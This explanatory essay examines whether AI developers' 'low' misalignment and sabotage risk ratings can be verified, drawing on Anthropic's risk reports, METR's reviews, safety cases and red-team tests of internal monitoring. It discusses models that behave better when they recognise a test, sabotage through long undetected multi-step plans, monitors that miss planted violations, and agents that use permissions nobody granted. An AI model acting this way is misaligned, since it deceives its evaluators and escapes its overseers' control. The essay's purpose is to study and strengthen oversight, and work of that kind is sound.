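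The numbers behind such words can vary widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10 percent, and US intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 percent. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, so that the controls fail in the other 40. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent, the chance that such misalignment exists and the controls fail is

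> 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4 percent

If it means 20 percent, the answer is 8 percent, which is twenty times as high and would worry most people more. Either figure would overstate the risk of catastrophe, because a misaligned model also has to be capable of causing one.

Anthropic gives four arguments for "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and the tests of their alignment. Two of the four support only "somewhat unlikely" on their own. Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, if a reader starts with even odds and each argument cuts the odds of misalignment to a third, the four together bring the odds to 81 to 1 against, a probability of about 1 percent. If all four share one weakness and are worth only as much as one, the odds are 3 to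 1 against, or 25 percent.

Tests of a new model and of earlier models could well share a weakness, because a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test would mislead its testers, and earlier models might have misled them in the same way. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment. It was also the main point of disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

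### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

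This last doubt weakens the rating considerably. Suppose Anthropic's methods return "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk really is low. If they also return "low" 60 percent of the time when the risk is high, a "low" verdict improves the odds of low risk by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. If that error rate is 5 percent instead, the factor is 19. The retailer could estimate how often its grader misses forbidden refunds by planting some in the test. Anthropic would have to build models with deliberately hidden misalignment and measure how many its methods miss. The result would apply to other models only if naturally occurring misalignment is about as hard to find.

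Outsiders can't repeat METR's review from the public document because Anthropic withheld examples that the reviewers saw. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers also had limited access, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed.

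METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much more access than for its previous work, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. That is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves readers trusting METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. They cannot test the claim themselves, as a transistor's buyer who distrusts the chart can by buying ten of the parts and testing them to destruction.

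### Why inability ratings lapse

Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four categories:

- Inability: the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting.
- Control: it might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it wouldn't, because it behaves as intended.
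- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system safe.

They expect developers to rely less on inability, the argument that a model can't do much harm, as systems become more capable. This argument is the most convenient one while it holds, because it doesn't require knowing what the model would try to do.

METR agrees with Anthropic mostly because of what the models cannot do, which was also part of its reasoning a year earlier. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing Opus 4's limited capabilities among its reasons. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said its evidence gave strong reassurance about plans that need long, reliable execution without anyone noticing, but less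 about harm from a single action.

A short calculation shows why the reassurance about long plans can disappear quickly. Suppose a harmful plan takes 100 steps, and the model has to complete every step correctly and unnoticed:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Raising the per-step success rate from 95 to 99 percent would look like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the whole plan about 60 times as likely to succeed. For a harm that takes one step, the same improvement changes almost nothing, because the model could already do it. These numbers are only illustrative, since real steps aren't independent and a model may recover from mistakes. Still, a small gain in per-step reliability could be why a developer can honestly report that one model is unable to carry out a harmful plan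 but can't report the same for the next.

The weights of a released model don't change, so a newer model doesn't by itself make the older one more dangerous, but better tools can. A developer that claims that a fixed model lacks a dangerous capability still has to state which tools and how much skilled help it assumed.

Anthropic's pilot report usefully set conditions under which its assessment would also apply to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. These conditions are the closest any of these reports comes to the line on a data sheet showing when the figures stop applying. An outsider can check whether a later model meets stated conditions, but can't check whether the people who wrote "low" still think it is accurate.

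Measuring inability also becomes harder as models improve, because a test can't show what a model is unable to do once the model completes nearly every task in it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this problem in Anthropic's February claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. Anthropic's evaluations had reached their ceiling, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. Even if all 16 agreed, they could be wrong, and if they were a random sample, up to 17 percent of their colleagues might still disagree, at 95 percent confidence.

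By August the problem was worse. Axios quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning threshold, like the safety buffers discussed under guard-banding, is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

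Anthropic's risk ratings have risen. In its update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for previous models, and warned that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. Its next rating was higher, at "low".

If the inability argument no longer holds, a safety claim has to rely more on control, which outsiders have begun to test. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise in March 2026 in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a second tester from Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises identify problems for a developer to fix, but they don't yield a failure rate. As with jailbreaks, a tester's success gives only an upper bound on the effort needed.

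### How other developers compare

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than a typical developer, which is why its claim is so open to criticism. Other companies mostly publish frameworks, documents describing how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process.

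The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Companies generally didn't quantify how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. Without a numerical risk tolerance, there is no value for p, the failure rate that a rating must limit.

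A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because the study graded documents and a company may do more than it writes down. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, but the revisions at Google and Anthropic still leave important limits unspecified, as the section on guard-banding described. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

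Flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows which tests will work, but it makes safety claims hard to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that public debate has turned to outside bodies that would verify or audit developers' safety, yet developers don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra would put publishing the evidence first. An auditor who finds that the retailer's agent issued 16 forbidden refunds in 10,000 conversations can conclude that its claim is false. It's hard to think of a comparable finding, short of a catastrophe, that would oblige a developer to withdraw the word "low".

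### What safety engineers object to

Clymer and colleagues borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those industries have objected to how AI researchers use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written from a safety engineering perspective, finds significant limitations in safety cases for frontier models and reworks an example about deceptive models and weapons-related capabilities.

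Much of the disagreement is about context. A British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers start by listing the hazards of that application, and the list shapes the design. An argument that starts from a finished model and its test scores skips this stage, so it may address everything the tests cover and still miss a hazard that nobody looked for.

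Safety cases have also failed in the industries that first used them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had left many hazards unresolved. A developer writing about its own model faces the same temptation to assume safety. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but it can't settle whether Claude itself is trustworthy.

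*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) sets out the University of York's alternative, a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case joins the social, ethical and technical evidence so that a reader can trace each conclusion to its support. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering context and matching effort to the risk. Evidence about a frontier model then supports one part of a wider case for a particular system in a particular setting.

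A developer's test of how well the model follows written rules would support one step in the retailer's safety argument for the refund agent. The retailer would add the payment cap, its own audits and its arrangements for customers who don't write in English. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that most ratings apply to a particular use. The approach is less suited to harms that arise before or outside any particular product, and York's researchers don't dispute that frontier models bring new hazards of that kind.

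### Reasons for broad claims

Developers have practical reasons for making broad, imprecise safety claims. They sell one model for thousands of uses and learn about many of those uses only after release. They also replace models quickly, so a thorough safety case for one could be obsolete before anyone finishes reviewing it. This is one argument for periodically assessing a whole company, which METR (2026) considers more promising than rating each model at its release. Such an assessment can include unreleased models and doesn't have to be finished before a launch.

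A catastrophe is also much rarer than a forbidden refund, so nobody can run enough trials to put a valid 95 percent confidence limit on its probability. A precise number with no data behind it would be worse than calling the risk "low".

These reasons justify considerable vagueness about customers' use of the models, but they are weaker for the developer's own use. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company, where it is both manufacturer and customer. There it chooses the tools, sets the permissions, runs the monitoring and keeps the records, much as a circuit designer controls the supply voltage and the heat sink.

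Anthropic could therefore publish narrower claims about events that come well before a catastrophe. One might give an upper limit on how many times per 10,000 tasks an internal agent uses a permission nobody gave it. Another might give the share of planted violations that the monitors catch and how many minutes they take to catch them. The time matters because some of this monitoring happens after the event, when it helps only if someone can still undo the damage. An outside tester could check both claims and might find either one false.
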